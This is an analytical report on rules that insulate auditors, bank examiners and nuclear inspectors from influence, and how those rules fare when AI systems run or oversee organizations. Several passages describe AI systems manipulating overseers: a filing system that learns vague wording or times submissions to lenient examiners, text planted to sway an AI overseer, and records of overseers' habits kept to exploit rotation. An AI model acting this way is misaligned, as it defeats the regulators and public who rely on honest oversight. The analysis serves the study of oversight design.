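# Overseer-insulation rules and the human channels of influence they assume

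## What an insulation rule blocks, and how to test one for human assumptions

Governments, investors and the public rely on overseers such as financial auditors, bank examiners and power plant inspectors. An overseer is a person, firm, agency or AI system with the task of checking an organization and reporting or acting on what it finds. The organization nearly always has something to gain from a lenient result. It can legitimately seek one by behaving better or producing relevant evidence, but it can also seek one by influencing the overseer in some other way. An influence channel is any such other way, and an insulation rule is a law or professional standard meant to close one. Examples range from rules in the accounting profession's codes of ethics to California's 2026 independence rules for auditors of AI.

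Insulation rules are justified partly because outsiders can see little of an overseer's work. An investor who reads an audit opinion cannot redo the audit, and the opinion is useful to her only if the client's wishes did not influence it. Such influence is hard to prove afterwards, because honest overseers also make lenient calls and an overseer may not notice her own bias. So lawmakers and professional bodies often forbid the circumstances that make bad decisions likely before any bad decision is made. These include a job offer, a tenth year on the same account, or a fee so large that the overseer depends on it.

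Most of these rules were written with people in mind, both as overseers and as the overseen. AI systems have begun to take over work inside some companies, and they could also take over checking those companies. A rule that depends on human careers, friendships and salaries may work poorly for such systems.

### Five familiar channels

Future employment is a channel of influence when an overseer may one day want a job at the organization she checks. A bank examiner who hopes to double her salary by moving to the bank has a reason to stay on good terms with its managers, even if nobody there has mentioned a job. The usual answer is a cooling-off period, during which a former overseer may not work for an organization she oversaw.

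Personal familiarity grows out of long contact. A restaurant inspector who has visited the same kitchen for ten years knows the owner's children by name and finds it awkward to write up a dirty fridge. Compulsory rotation limits this familiarity by replacing the individual overseer after a set time.

Fee dependence is the overseer's reliance on income from the organization it checks. A small accounting firm that earns half its revenue from one client can hardly afford to lose that client over a disputed figure. Rules about who pays the overseer, and how much, address this dependence.

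Public agencies are also exposed to budget leverage, which is the power to raise, cut or withhold an overseer's funding, either directly or through a legislature. For example, a haulage company tired of fines for overweight trucks might persuade the county to halve the budget for weigh stations. Fewer trucks would then get weighed, even though no inspector had received anything or changed his mind.

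The last of the five is the threat of removal. A city auditor whom the mayor can fire at will will hesitate to criticize the mayor's office. Removal protection makes this threat harder to carry out by allowing an overseer to be removed only for stated causes.

### The accountants' list of threats

Accountants have sorted the same ground in another way. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) writes an international code of ethics for the profession, and ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants’ Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), the rulebook of a large professional body, reproduces it. The code has five categories of threat:

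- Self-interest: a financial or other interest will improperly influence the accountant's judgment or behavior.
- Self-review: the accountant will not properly evaluate an earlier judgment or piece of work, her own or a colleague's, on which she now relies.
- Advocacy: the accountant will promote a client's position so far that her objectivity suffers.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship will make the accountant too sympathetic to the client's interests, or too accepting of its work.
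- Intimidation: actual or perceived pressure will deter the accountant from acting objectively.

The five channels are ways to influence an overseer, while the IESBA threats are effects on the overseer's judgment, so the two lists only partly overlap. Future employment and fee dependence both create a self-interest threat. Fear of dismissal and fear of a budget cut are both intimidation threats. But the haulage company's success with the county fits none of the five IESBA categories, because it reduced the number of inspections without affecting any inspector's judgment.

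Self-review and advocacy have no counterpart among the five channels. They can arise from the overseer's own past work or loyalties, even if the overseen organization does nothing. With AI, self-review can occur when a company uses a model to write its reports and the auditor uses the same model to check them. But the definition of self-review covers only earlier work by the accountant or by "another individual" in the same firm or employing organization, so it doesn't cover work by a model that both sides rent from a supplier.

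Under the code, an accountant must identify threats and judge whether they are at an acceptable level. If they are not, she must remove the circumstances that create them, apply safeguards, or decline or end the work. The code is therefore more open-ended than a hiring ban. Its drafters concede that they cannot define every situation that creates a threat, and an accountant must also act on new ones, but the weakness of this approach is that it depends on her noticing them.

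Some passages of the code already treat technology as a possible source of skewed judgment. Its examples of bias include automation bias, the tendency to favor the output of automated systems even when human reasoning or contrary information casts doubt on it. Its description of objectivity also rules out undue influence from, or undue reliance on, technology, people or organizations. Both passages are about skewed judgment in a human accountant.

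### Sender, medium, receiver

Influence has a sender, a receiver, and a medium that carries it, such as a job, a fee or a message. Drafters of a rule can assume a human at any of these points, and the consequences differ a good deal depending on which.

The cooling-off period for bank examiners temporarily bars them from taking a job at a bank they have examined. The ban still works if the bank uses an AI system to recruit promising examiners, because it binds the human examiner, regardless of who or what thought of hiring her. But if an AI system does the examining, the ban prohibits something that cannot happen, because the system has no career and will never apply to the bank.

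If a channel of influence disappeared along with the human overseer, a rule that blocks it may do no harm. Problems arise when the influence moves to another medium or a nearby receiver. An AI overseer draws no salary, but the firm that operates it collects a fee, and that firm's managers can fear losing a client as much as any accountant can. A rule against fee dependence would still be useful in that case, provided its wording covers the operator. The test is therefore to find each point where a rule assumes a human, then check whether putting an AI system there closes the channel or only moves it.

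### The test on one statute

The U.S. federal bribery statute is a good test case because its wording shows all three points. *Bribery of public officials and witnesses* (18 U.S.C. § 201) punishes anyone who "corruptly gives, offers or promises anything of value to any public official" with intent to influence an official act.

**"Whoever"** refers to the sender. Section 201 does not define the word, but the Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for federal statutes, extends it to corporations and other firms as well as individuals. An AI system is neither a firm nor an individual, but the company that deploys it could be prosecuted even if software made the offer. The company can pay the fine, which may reach three times the value of the bribe, but only a human can serve the prison term of up to fifteen years.

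The receiver must be a **"public official,"** which includes a member of Congress, an officer or employee of the United States, a juror, or a "person acting for or on behalf of the United States" in an official function. That last phrase can cover people who aren't federal employees, such as a contractor who inspects on an agency's behalf. On any ordinary reading, it does not cover an AI system. It also excludes overseers who do not act for the federal government, such as a private auditor hired by the company or an embedded evaluator (an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access close to an employee's).

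**"Anything of value"** is a broad phrase. The benefit need not be money, and it need not go to the official, since the offense also covers an offer to an official to give something to "any other person or entity." If a company promised an agency head free computing time for the agency's AI overseer, the agency head would be the receiver and the phrase would plausibly apply. It probably wouldn't cover a persuasive memo or a sentence planted in a document to change an AI overseer's verdict, because neither is a gift, though either might influence a decision more than cash would.

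**"Corruptly" and "with intent."** The U.S. Department of Justice's archived guidance, *Bribery Of Public Officials*, divides section 201 into two offenses. The one commonly called bribery requires intent to influence, or a return for being influenced. The lesser offense, which carries a maximum of two years in prison, covers a gift "for or because of" an official act and does not include the word "corruptly." The prosecutor must still connect the gift to the act through somebody's reasons for giving it. A company's reasons ordinarily come from the people who act for it. If an AI system made the offer and no employee planned it or knew of it, the prosecutor needs another source of intent, and section 201 doesn't provide a way to find one.

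The statute therefore still works fairly well when an AI makes the offer, as long as a human is ultimately behind it. It doesn't cover an offer made to an AI, however corrupt the human making it, because an AI doesn't meet the definition of a public official.

### Influence without a plan

The intent requirement matters because an AI system could influence an overseer without anyone intending it. Suppose a company uses an AI system to draft its filings to a regulator, and trains it to raise the share that the regulator accepts. Better evidence and clearer tables are harmless ways to raise that share, but vague wording around a bad result may also raise it, as may submitting on days when the more lenient examiner is on duty. The training rewards whatever gets filings accepted, so if the dubious methods work, the system will tend to use them, even though no manager chose them and the system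 may contain nothing that resembles a plan to corrupt the regulator.

In deliberate influence, by contrast, a person or an AI system aims to change what the overseer does and chooses means to do so. The boundary is not sharp, because a capable system that pursues approval as a goal might start to plan for it. The regulator would receive much the same filing whether or not the system had planned. The problem is not unique to machines, since a sales team on commission also learns what works without much reflection on why.

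The distinction matters in law, though. A prosecution under the U.S. Code requires proof of intent, so it suits the deliberate case. A regulator can enforce a cooling-off period or a rotation rule from dates alone, without asking what anybody meant. The IESBA code includes both approaches in its definition of independence. Independence of mind is a state of mind free from influences that compromise judgment. Independence in appearance means avoiding facts and circumstances from which a reasonable and informed third party would probably conclude that the auditor's integrity or objectivity had been compromised. Rules based on circumstances seem better suited to approval-seeking systems, provided somebody has anticipated the circumstance and written it down.

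### Three situations, and how near they are

In an AI-run organization, AI systems make the everyday decisions, including how to deal with overseers, regardless of who legally owns it. When the overseers are human, the usual channels of influence still work. An examiner can still want a job and an auditor can still fear losing a fee, so rules that bind the human receiver mostly hold. The organization may favor different channels, though, because an AI system can easily write to every official individually but can't meet them over lunch.

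The situation is reversed when an AI oversees a human-run organization. The managers have all the usual motives, and money to act on them, but the overseer cannot take a job or enjoy a friendship. The managers then direct their pressure at the people who build, operate, pay for and can switch off the overseer, and at the material it processes. When both sides are AI, rules about careers and acquaintance apply mainly to the owners and operators in the background.

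A fully AI-run organization is a projection. The most detailed public figures on how far one company has moved toward it come from the company itself, the AI developer Anthropic. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, covers, among other things, how much of its AI research and development its own model, Claude, performs. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging*, Claude "leads" 26% of that work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" refers to level AL4 on a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement (AL0) to full autonomy (AL5). At AL4, the system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work is at AL4 or at AL3, where AI collaborates under close human direction. Anthropic also stated that Claude is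 not fully autonomous in any part of the work it measured, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

These numbers warrant some caution because Anthropic derived them from internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. The numbers also cover only research and development. A company could hand most of its coding to AI and still have its lawyers write every letter to a regulator. Such a company would not be AI-run in the sense that matters for insulation rules, which depends on who writes the letters.

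An outside assessment supports this. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR heard there that research advances mainly with AI assistance and that fully autonomous contributions are not yet the main source of progress, though there are signs that they will soon play a larger part. In a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish similarly took METR's conclusion to mean that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Readers cannot verify much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had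 found most informative. More generally, *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describes public evidence on the automation of AI research as almost fully dependent on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

Something like AI overseeing AI exists on a small scale inside a single company. Mint reports that about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that an automated monitor screened every action before it took effect. It blocked roughly one decision in 47,000. A separate system reviews the agents' work afterwards and flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a human. The monitors belong to the same company as the agents, so they are not independent overseers, and no insulation rule of the familiar kind separates them.

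## Future employment: the one-year hiring ban for US bank examiners

A senior bank examiner in the United States who leaves her agency must wait a year before taking a paid job at the bank she was responsible for examining. Congress created this cooling-off period in December 2004 as a small part of an intelligence reform law, and it took effect a year later. It is now section 1820(k) of the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*. The ban is aimed at the revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they regulate.

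### Who falls under the ban

The ban applies only to former officers and employees of the federal banking agencies and the Federal Reserve Banks who served as the "senior examiner" of a particular bank, or in an equivalent post, for at least two of their last twelve months in the job. For one year after leaving, they may not "knowingly" accept compensation as an employee, officer, director or consultant from that bank or any company that controls it. During that year, a former senior examiner of a holding company (a company that owns banks) may not work for that company or any bank it controls.

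Congress left the definition of a senior examiner to the agencies. In the Federal Register's *One-Year Post-Employment Restrictions for Senior Examiners* (2005), they set three conditions, all of which an examiner must meet. Her agency must have authorized her to conduct examinations and given her continuing, broad and lead responsibility for examining the bank. That responsibility must also make up a substantial part of her work and require her to deal routinely with officers or employees of the bank or its affiliates.

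Many examiners fall outside this definition. Someone who leads a review of a bank's information systems can join the bank the next day, as can someone who visits only for short periodic examinations or divides her time among many banks. The agencies reasoned that these examiners are unlikely to develop the kind of relationship with one bank that Congress had in mind. The two-month condition also exempts some lead examiners. One who changes assignments and stays at the agency for eleven more months has spent only one of her last twelve months on the old bank, so she can join it as soon as she leaves the agency.

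If an examiner breaks the ban, the agency can remove her from the new job and bar her from every insured bank for up to five years, seek a fine of up to $250,000, or do both. The head of an agency may waive the ban in a particular case by certifying in writing that the waiver would not affect the integrity of the agency's supervision. The bank faces no penalty under section 1820(k), since the agencies stated that their rules place no obligations on banking organizations.

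Nearly all of the statute's operative words assume a person with a career. They cover "his or her employment" as an examiner, its "termination date," and the compensation she accepts in a later job. The penalties remove her from that job, bar her from the rest of the industry, or fine her. The agencies' explanation also describes the relationship between examiner and bank in social terms, as "meaningful," "dedicated" and "sustained." A company cannot be an officer or employee of a banking agency, so the rule does not cover companies, even though the word "person" could in principle include them.

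### The consultant rule in practice

The drafters foresaw that a former examiner might work for her old bank through another firm. The agencies read the rule as allowing her to join a consulting firm that has the bank as a client, as long as she does not personally take part in the firm's work for the bank.

This rule came up in 2014, when Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal four months after the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had forced him to resign as an examiner, according to American Banker's *Goldman Agrees to Pay $50M to Settle N.Y. Fed Leak Case*. Goldman assigned him to a team advising a bank he had examined, even though the firm had received a copy of a notice forbidding him to do such work. The notice, which WealthBriefing quotes, closely follows the wording of section 1820(k). WealthBriefing also reports that Bansal obtained about 35 documents from a former colleague at the New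 York Fed.

New York State's financial regulator punished Goldman. Besides paying the $50 million, the firm agreed to stay out of certain consulting work for three years, Courthouse News reported. The Federal Reserve Board (2015) permanently barred Bansal from banking after he pleaded guilty to stealing confidential information. The written notice had not kept him off the work, and the heaviest penalties resulted from the leak.

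### Quid pro quo or schooling

The two main accounts of how the prospect of a bank job might change an examiner's behavior predict opposite effects. In the quid pro quo account, the examiner overlooks a bank's problems, and the bank later hires her in return. In the "regulatory schooling" account, banks value her for mastering rules they find difficult. She therefore gains from making the rules complicated and enforcing them strictly, because banks will then pay more for someone who understands them, and the resulting harm is needless complexity.

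A cooling-off period directly addresses the quid pro quo account. It does much less about schooling, because an examiner who knows the rules well is valuable to every bank, and section 1820(k) bars her from only one bank or banking group.

Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, tried to use career data to distinguish between the two accounts. They used a professional networking site to collect the public résumés of 34,064 people who had at some point worked for a federal or state banking regulator. For each year, they recorded whether each person was in regulation, in the private sector, studying or unemployed. They also counted the most severe formal actions, such as cease-and-desist orders and suspensions of deposit insurance, that each federal agency took against banks in each state.

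If regulators get jobs in industry by being lenient, they should find it harder to move there when enforcement is strict. Under the schooling account, strict enforcement should lead more people to enter regulation to learn the rules, and more to leave to sell what they have learned. Lucca and colleagues found that both flows rose. Their estimates imply that ten extra severe actions by an agency in a given state and year were associated with a rise of about 2.5 percentage points in a person's chance of entering regulation, but only 0.4 points in the chance of leaving. The pattern held when they compared states and agencies within the same year, so the national business cycle cannot explain it. They concluded that the results were inconsistent with quid pro quo and broadly consistent with schooling.

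This evidence is fairly indirect, and the authors call it "admittedly naïve." Their data do not link any examiner to a decision about the bank that later hired her. If a few lenient examiners won jobs at the banks they favored in a year when their agency was otherwise strict, the totals would not reveal it. The sample also includes agency staff of every kind, and the authors count a move to any private employer as leaving. A simpler explanation for the rise in entries is that agencies need more staff when local banks are in trouble, and troubled banks also attract more enforcement. The authors also acknowledge that the number of enforcement actions does not measure how complex the rules are.

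### Leniency toward future employers at the patent office

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) avoids the biggest of these problems by looking at individual decisions by patent examiners. It links just over a million U.S. patent applications to the examiners who decided them, and then to the law firms that some of those examiners later joined. Law firms file most applications for inventors, and their names appear prominently on the correspondence, so an examiner knows which firm she is dealing with. In 2024, examiners typically earned about $75,000 to $104,000 after two years, while a patent attorney could start at as much as $160,000.

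The patent office sends each application to a specialized unit, which assigns it to an examiner more or less at random, so examiners can't easily pick out strong applications from firms they like. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared each examiner's decisions on applications from her future employer with her decisions on other firms' applications, adjusting for differences between firms. Examiners who later left for a law firm approved that firm's applications 8.5 to 11.9 percentage points more often, a relative increase of 12.6% to 17.6%, depending on the statistical model.

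Favoritism is not the only possible reason for such a gap. An examiner might come to admire a firm because it files good applications, approve them on their merits, and later apply for a job there. The authors ran several checks on this:

- **Nearby firms.** Examiners were also more lenient toward firms in the same ZIP code as their future employer, by about 5 percentage points in the model with the most controls. These firms never hired them but were plausible places to apply.
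- **Hiring conditions.** The extra leniency toward the future employer averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong private job growth and 7.4 points in weak years.
- **Old colleges.** Examiners tended to find jobs near the colleges they had attended, and those who later left the patent office approved more applications from firms near their old colleges. Examiners who stayed at the office showed no such pattern. Since the examiners chose their colleges before they started work, the quality of a firm's applications cannot have caused this preference.
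- **Patent quality.** Patents that went to an examiner's future employer received 21% to 27% fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that she had lowered the bar.

Together, these checks make it hard to explain the results unless job prospects had some effect on decisions. They do not show what the examiners intended. Tabakovic and Wollmann emphasize that an explicit deal, a tacit understanding and a social norm would all look the same in the data. An examiner might simply avoid annoying somebody she will soon ask for a job. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?* describes the study as proof of quid pro quo, which is too strong if the phrase means an agreed exchange.

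Lucca and colleagues can say even less about intent, since they observe neither the decisions nor the job offers. Their results count against a simple quid pro quo in which strict enforcement generally closes off private careers, but they don't rule out the kind of selective leniency found among patent examiners.

How far the patent results apply to banks is uncertain. A patent examiner decides largely alone, and her supervisor's approval is mostly a formality, while section 1820 directs the banking agencies to have their examiners consult one another about each bank. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that the revolving door can be more desirable at some agencies than at others. Settling the question for section 1820(k) would take a study that links individual bank ratings to examiners' later employers.

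### The case for and against restrictions

Both studies also give reasons for caution about longer bans. Lucca and colleagues found that regulators were already struggling to keep staff, and they worry that tighter restrictions would make recruitment harder still. About 88% of those who entered regulation in 1988 stayed at least three years, compared with about 64% of those who entered two decades later. Tabakovic and Wollmann add that the hope of a better job may encourage examiners to work harder. In their data, patents approved by examiners who later left for law firms received roughly 6% to 9% more citations than their colleagues' patents, apart from the ones that went to future or prospective employers.

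Evidence from other parts of the federal government suggests that the loss of recruits may be small. In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023) studied payroll data on 22 million federal employees, some of whom face restrictions on later work once their base salary passes a threshold. Salaries cluster just below that threshold, which suggests that some employees give up pay to keep their options open. According to the Drexel LeBow business school's summary, also titled *Closing the Revolving Door*, they estimate that removing all such restrictions would increase leniency by almost 3%, while tightening them would reduce the supply of labor to the public sector by only 0.14%. The second estimate covers only the number of workers, so agencies might still lose some of their most capable ones.

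The clustering also shows that people adjust their behavior to stay outside a ban. Wirsching, in *Sorting for K Street*, found the same thing among congressional staff, who kept their salaries below the level that triggers a one-year ban on lobbying their former employers. The ban in Section 1820(k) depends on job duties and months of service instead of salary, but an examiner who plans ahead can adjust those too if her agency cooperates.

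### The ban at an AI-run bank

No bank is run by AI today, so the ban's effect on such a bank has to be inferred from the statute's wording and the studies above.

The ban should remain mostly useful when a human examines an AI-run bank, because it binds the person who accepts the pay. "Knowingly" refers to what the examiner knew, and nobody has to prove what the bank intended. This would help if the bank's recruitment system had learned that easier examinations tend to follow when it hires former examiners, and had started to favor them without any plan to corrupt anyone.

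However, a bank that has handed most of its management to AI systems might have few senior posts to offer, so an examiner would have less reason to hope for one. The patent study gives some idea of the effect, since leniency was about half as large in years of weak job growth. An AI-run bank could also still appoint human directors and pay human consultants, and the ban covers both roles. It may want former examiners for these roles because they know how the agency makes decisions, and they could remain worth hiring after most other people are not.

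The agencies count an examiner as senior only if she deals routinely with "officers or employees" of the bank or its affiliates. At an AI-run bank, she might spend her days questioning AI agents, which are neither. If so, she could have sole charge of the bank's examination and still fall outside the ban. The FDIC's version of the rule still included this condition in July 2026, according to the eCFR's *One-Year Restriction on Post-Employment Activities of Senior Examiners* (2005). The condition comes from the agencies' regulations, not the statute, so they could probably remove it without going back to Congress.

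The bank could also arrange for someone else to pay the examiner. The table shows how the text of section 1820(k) and the agencies' 2005 interpretation apply to a former senior examiner of a bank in her first year after leaving the agency.

| Who pays her | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|
| The bank | Yes |
| A company that controls the bank | Yes |
| Another subsidiary of the bank's parent | No, according to the agencies |
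| A supplier or consulting firm that works for the bank | Only if she personally works on the bank's matters |
| A venture in which the bank has invested | Not on the face of the text, unless the venture controls the bank or she works on the bank's matters |

A court might disregard an affiliate or a venture that only passed on the bank's money, because the compensation would arguably still come from the bank. The ban would be much harder to apply to a real job at a real supplier. If the job were a reward for a specific official act, the federal bribery statute could apply, but a prosecutor would have to prove intent. Section 1820(k) also does not cover an examiner who looks for a job while she is still examining the bank. That is left to other ethics rules, whereas California's 2026 rules for auditors of AI include a clause on job-seeking.

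These gaps exist for human-run banks too. AI systems might widen them by making it easy to set up companies and find each examiner a suitable position among the bank's affiliates and suppliers. The bank would not have to promise anyone a job, since patent examiners were lenient even toward firms that were just located near their future employer.

### When the examiner is an AI system

If an AI system does the examining, there is no examiner for the ban to cover, but the bank could still offer jobs to the people who configure, test and maintain the system. An engineer who can change how the system weighs bad loans may have more influence than any single examiner, and her changes would affect every bank it covers. Yet she would probably fall outside section 1820(k), because she has no lead responsibility for a particular bank and may never speak to anyone who works there. On paper, she resembles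 the examiners responsible for many banks, whom the agencies deliberately left out. A human official who signs off on the system's findings for one bank is more likely to count as its senior examiner, provided she still deals routinely with its staff.

Extending the ban to such engineers would probably take an act of Congress, because the statute covers only people with "continuing, broad responsibility" for examining a specific institution. Even an extended ban would apply only to people who work for the agency. If an outside vendor supplied the system, the vendor's engineers could go straight to work for the bank, and the vendor would have its own interest in renewing its contract.

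## Personal familiarity: rotating audit partners and nuclear plant inspectors

An overseer who wants nothing from the organization she checks can still come to favor it. After years of regular contact, she knows its managers and has found most of their explanations sound. When they explain away an odd figure, she tends to believe them, and she doesn't think of herself as biased. A cooling-off period doesn't help, because she has no plans to work there. The usual remedy is rotation, which in the United States applies to the partners who lead audits of listed companies and to the inspectors stationed at nuclear power plants.

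### Bias without a bargain

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar Kwak (2013) uses "cultural capture" to mean influence that works through a regulator's social world. According to ProMarket, an online publication on competition and regulation, he argued that before the 2008 crisis the financial sector won over federal agencies partly by convincing them that deregulation served the public. In his account, regulators are more likely to adopt a position when its advocates seem to belong to their own group, have higher social, economic or intellectual status, or have social relationships with them.

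The outcome can look the same as bribery even when there is no corruption. Kwak's *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture* (2013), a short post about the chapter, concedes that the hard part was telling cultural capture apart from ideology. A regulator who favored light rules before she met a banker is following her own opinion, but her decisions may look just like those of a colleague whom bankers won over.

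Rotation mainly addresses the third mechanism, relationships. A new audit partner may still have the same professional background as the client's finance chief and defer to a celebrated chief executive as readily as her predecessor did.

In *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) use "moral seduction theory" to explain why auditors fail to notice their own bias. The theory holds that professionals are often unaware of how far conflicts of interest have compromised them. People tend to look for flaws in conclusions they dislike and accept welcome ones without much scrutiny. An auditor who wants the accounts to be right can therefore go easy on them while believing she is being fair.

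Experiments support part of this account. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) compared people's public statements with their private judgments. Affiliation with an interested party easily swayed participants, even when they had clear incentives to be objective. Their private judgments were consistent with their public ones, which suggests that they believed their own biased assessments. Someone who was knowingly misreporting would have kept a more accurate private estimate. But the experiments tested affiliation with one side, not trust built up over years, so they are better evidence that such bias can be unconscious than that it grows with time.

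Unlike the accountants' code of ethics, a limit on years of service does not rely on the auditor to notice her own bias.

### Five years for an audit partner

American accountants have rotated audit partners since the 1970s, when their professional body introduced a seven-year limit for lead partners, who could return after two years away. Congress tightened the limit in section 203 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the collapse of Enron, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates listed companies, wrote the detailed rules. The lead partner and the review partner, who checks the lead partner's work, must now leave a client after five consecutive years in either role and stay away for five (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*). The audit firm can keep the client.

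The rule is meant to limit how close a partner and a client can become, and to bring in someone who did not approve the earlier audit procedures and can take a "fresh look" at them. If closeness harms audits, audit quality should decline toward the fifth year. If a fresh look helps, old errors should surface soon after a new partner arrives.

Researchers long struggled to test either prediction because American audit firms did not have to disclose partners' names until 2017. Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans (2017), in *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations*, found some names in public letters between companies and the SEC, which are sometimes copied to the partner. Companies with a new partner were no more or less likely to misstate their accounts than those that kept theirs. But they discovered and announced more restatements (corrections to published accounts), so the new partners may have helped to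 uncover old errors. These companies also increased their allowances for tax benefits they might never be able to use, a figure that depends heavily on judgment.

Gipper and colleagues had much better data, from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the auditors of listed companies. Their sample covers more than 3,300 clients of six large audit firms between 2008 and 2014, with 3,852 changes of lead partner. Their measures of audit quality included restatements, opinions on the client's internal controls, problems found by PCAOB inspectors, and accruals, which are accounting entries for income or costs that have not yet turned into cash and that managers can use to flatter a company's results. Their models adjusted for lasting differences between clients, so partners with difficult clients would not distort the findings.

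On average, they found no decline in quality over the five years. Their tests could have detected a change in accruals as small as 0.07% of a client's total assets per year, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the result. The one exception was that clients announced more restatements in the first two years after a partner change, consistent with what Laurion and colleagues had found.

Gipper and colleagues favor the interpretation that five years is short enough to prevent a decline, at least in a country with strict oversight and frequent lawsuits against auditors. But there may have been little decline to prevent. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations, because the law does not let a partner stay for a sixth year. The earlier studies they cite are also inconclusive, having found better, worse and unchanged audits after mandatory rotation, often in small samples or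 other countries.

Replacing more of the team seems to have a larger effect. When a new lead partner arrived with a new review partner or senior manager, clients were more likely to restate their accounts, and auditors were more likely to report problems with internal controls. The PCAOB's *Data Points* shows a similar pattern when companies change audit firms. Between 2005 and 2024, an average of 29% of companies with the most serious kind of restatement had changed auditors in the year before, compared with about 11% of companies generally.

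Some of these companies may have changed auditors because they were already in trouble. The same problem affects partner changes, since 38% of those within audit firms came before the five-year limit. Gipper and colleagues found that early departures they could not explain by retirement, promotion or similar reasons were more likely after a restatement or a bad PCAOB inspection. They also mention that a client might press for a new partner after a disagreement over accounting. Section 203 sets a maximum term for partners but no minimum, so it does not protect a strict partner from a client who wants her replaced early.

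### What each change costs

A new partner has to learn the client's business, and audit hours jump in her first year. Fees drop, perhaps because she has no relationship with the client yet and finds it harder to ask for more money, or because the client uses the change to bargain. The audit firm makes up for this later in her five-year term, as fees rise and hours fall.

Gipper and colleagues found signs that firms plan ahead for their larger clients by letting the next partner "shadow" the current one during her last year. Shadowing preserves knowledge of the client, but the new partner also learns to see the client partly as her predecessor does. Changing audit firms is more disruptive. PCAOB inspectors find more problems in the new firm's first years with a client, which is consistent with unfamiliarity, but the new auditors also report more weaknesses in the client's internal controls,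 which is consistent with a fresh look.

### Ten years at a nuclear plant

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at power plants, usually two at a site with one or two reactors. These inspectors see far more of the plant's staff than an auditor sees of a client. *Commissioner Hanson's Comments on SECY-25-0042* (Hanson, 2025) points out that they also have to live in the surrounding community. An inspector may write up a violation and meet the manager responsible at a school football game the same evening.

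From 1997 to September 2025, the NRC limited an inspector's tour at one plant to seven years, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025). In 2024, the agency issued a policy that allowed exceptions, but another chapter of its manual kept the strict limit. The Inspector General found that the inconsistent guidance could contribute to the appearance of a conflict of interest. The NRC responded by deleting the strict version.

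The commissioners then raised the limit to ten years. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025), the memorandum that records their decision, attributes the change to continued difficulty in filling inspector posts. Hanson voted for it for the same reason, noting that the old rule forced inspectors to move at least every seven years. NRC staff had concluded that existing safeguards would detect any loss of objectivity. The commissioners asked for a later assessment only of the change's effect on recruitment and retention. They also told staff to let inspectors telework full time for up to three years at the end of a tour so that they wouldn't have to move. An inspector could therefore leave the post and still live near the plant's managers.

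The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), in force since July 1, sets the current terms. A promotion from resident to senior resident inspector at the same site does not restart the ten-year period. A regional administrator can let an inspector whose tour ends in winter or early spring stay until summer, but a longer extension needs approval from the head of the NRC's reactor office. Former inspectors should not normally return to the same plant. A regional administrator can make an exception once an inspector has spent at least four years on other assignments, after considering factors such as how many of the plant's senior managers have changed.

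Other rules are meant to keep inspectors objective during the ten years. The NRC's *Oversight and Objectivity of Inspectors and Examiners at Licensee Facilities* defines objectivity as freedom from "both partiality and antagonism" toward a plant or its employees. Resident inspectors must spend at least one week a year inspecting another site. Their managers must watch them at work once a year if practicable, and assess their objectivity in their annual reviews. Among other things, managers consider whether an inspector independently verifies information from the plant. This can reveal excessive trust that the inspector hasn't noticed in herself, though a manager who visits occasionally will see only a sample of her work.

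No comparable study tests how an inspector's judgment changes between her seventh and tenth years at a plant. The audit research doesn't help much, because it covers partners who leave after five years and don't live near their clients. The case for ten years therefore rests on the staffing problem and on the staff's confidence in the safeguards.

### When only one side forgets

At an AI-run plant, the inspector would have fewer managers to befriend, but she could still become too trusting. If the plant's AI system had been right about worn valves for six years, she might stop checking its reports. Its apparent expertise could also have some of the effect that Kwak attributes to status. A limit on her tour would therefore still be useful.

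But rotation also assumes that what an organization learns about an overseer loses most of its value when the overseer leaves. A plant manager may know after several years that one inspector cares a lot about fire doors and rarely looks at maintenance logs. This knowledge helps little once the inspector has gone, and the manager will eventually forget it or leave too. The NRC's rule on returning inspectors reflects this by treating turnover among the plant's managers as relevant.

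An AI-run organization could keep a full, searchable record of every past overseer's questions and preferences, including which answers satisfied her and what she never asked about. Rotation would then reset only the overseer's side of the relationship. Turnover among managers would also offer less protection against familiarity, because the plant could replace its AI model every year and pass the record on to each new one.

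Human organizations keep files on their overseers too, and a long-serving finance chief may outlast three audit partners. But people rarely write down every exchange, and few would look through thousands of old questions before answering an email. An AI system could easily do so every time.

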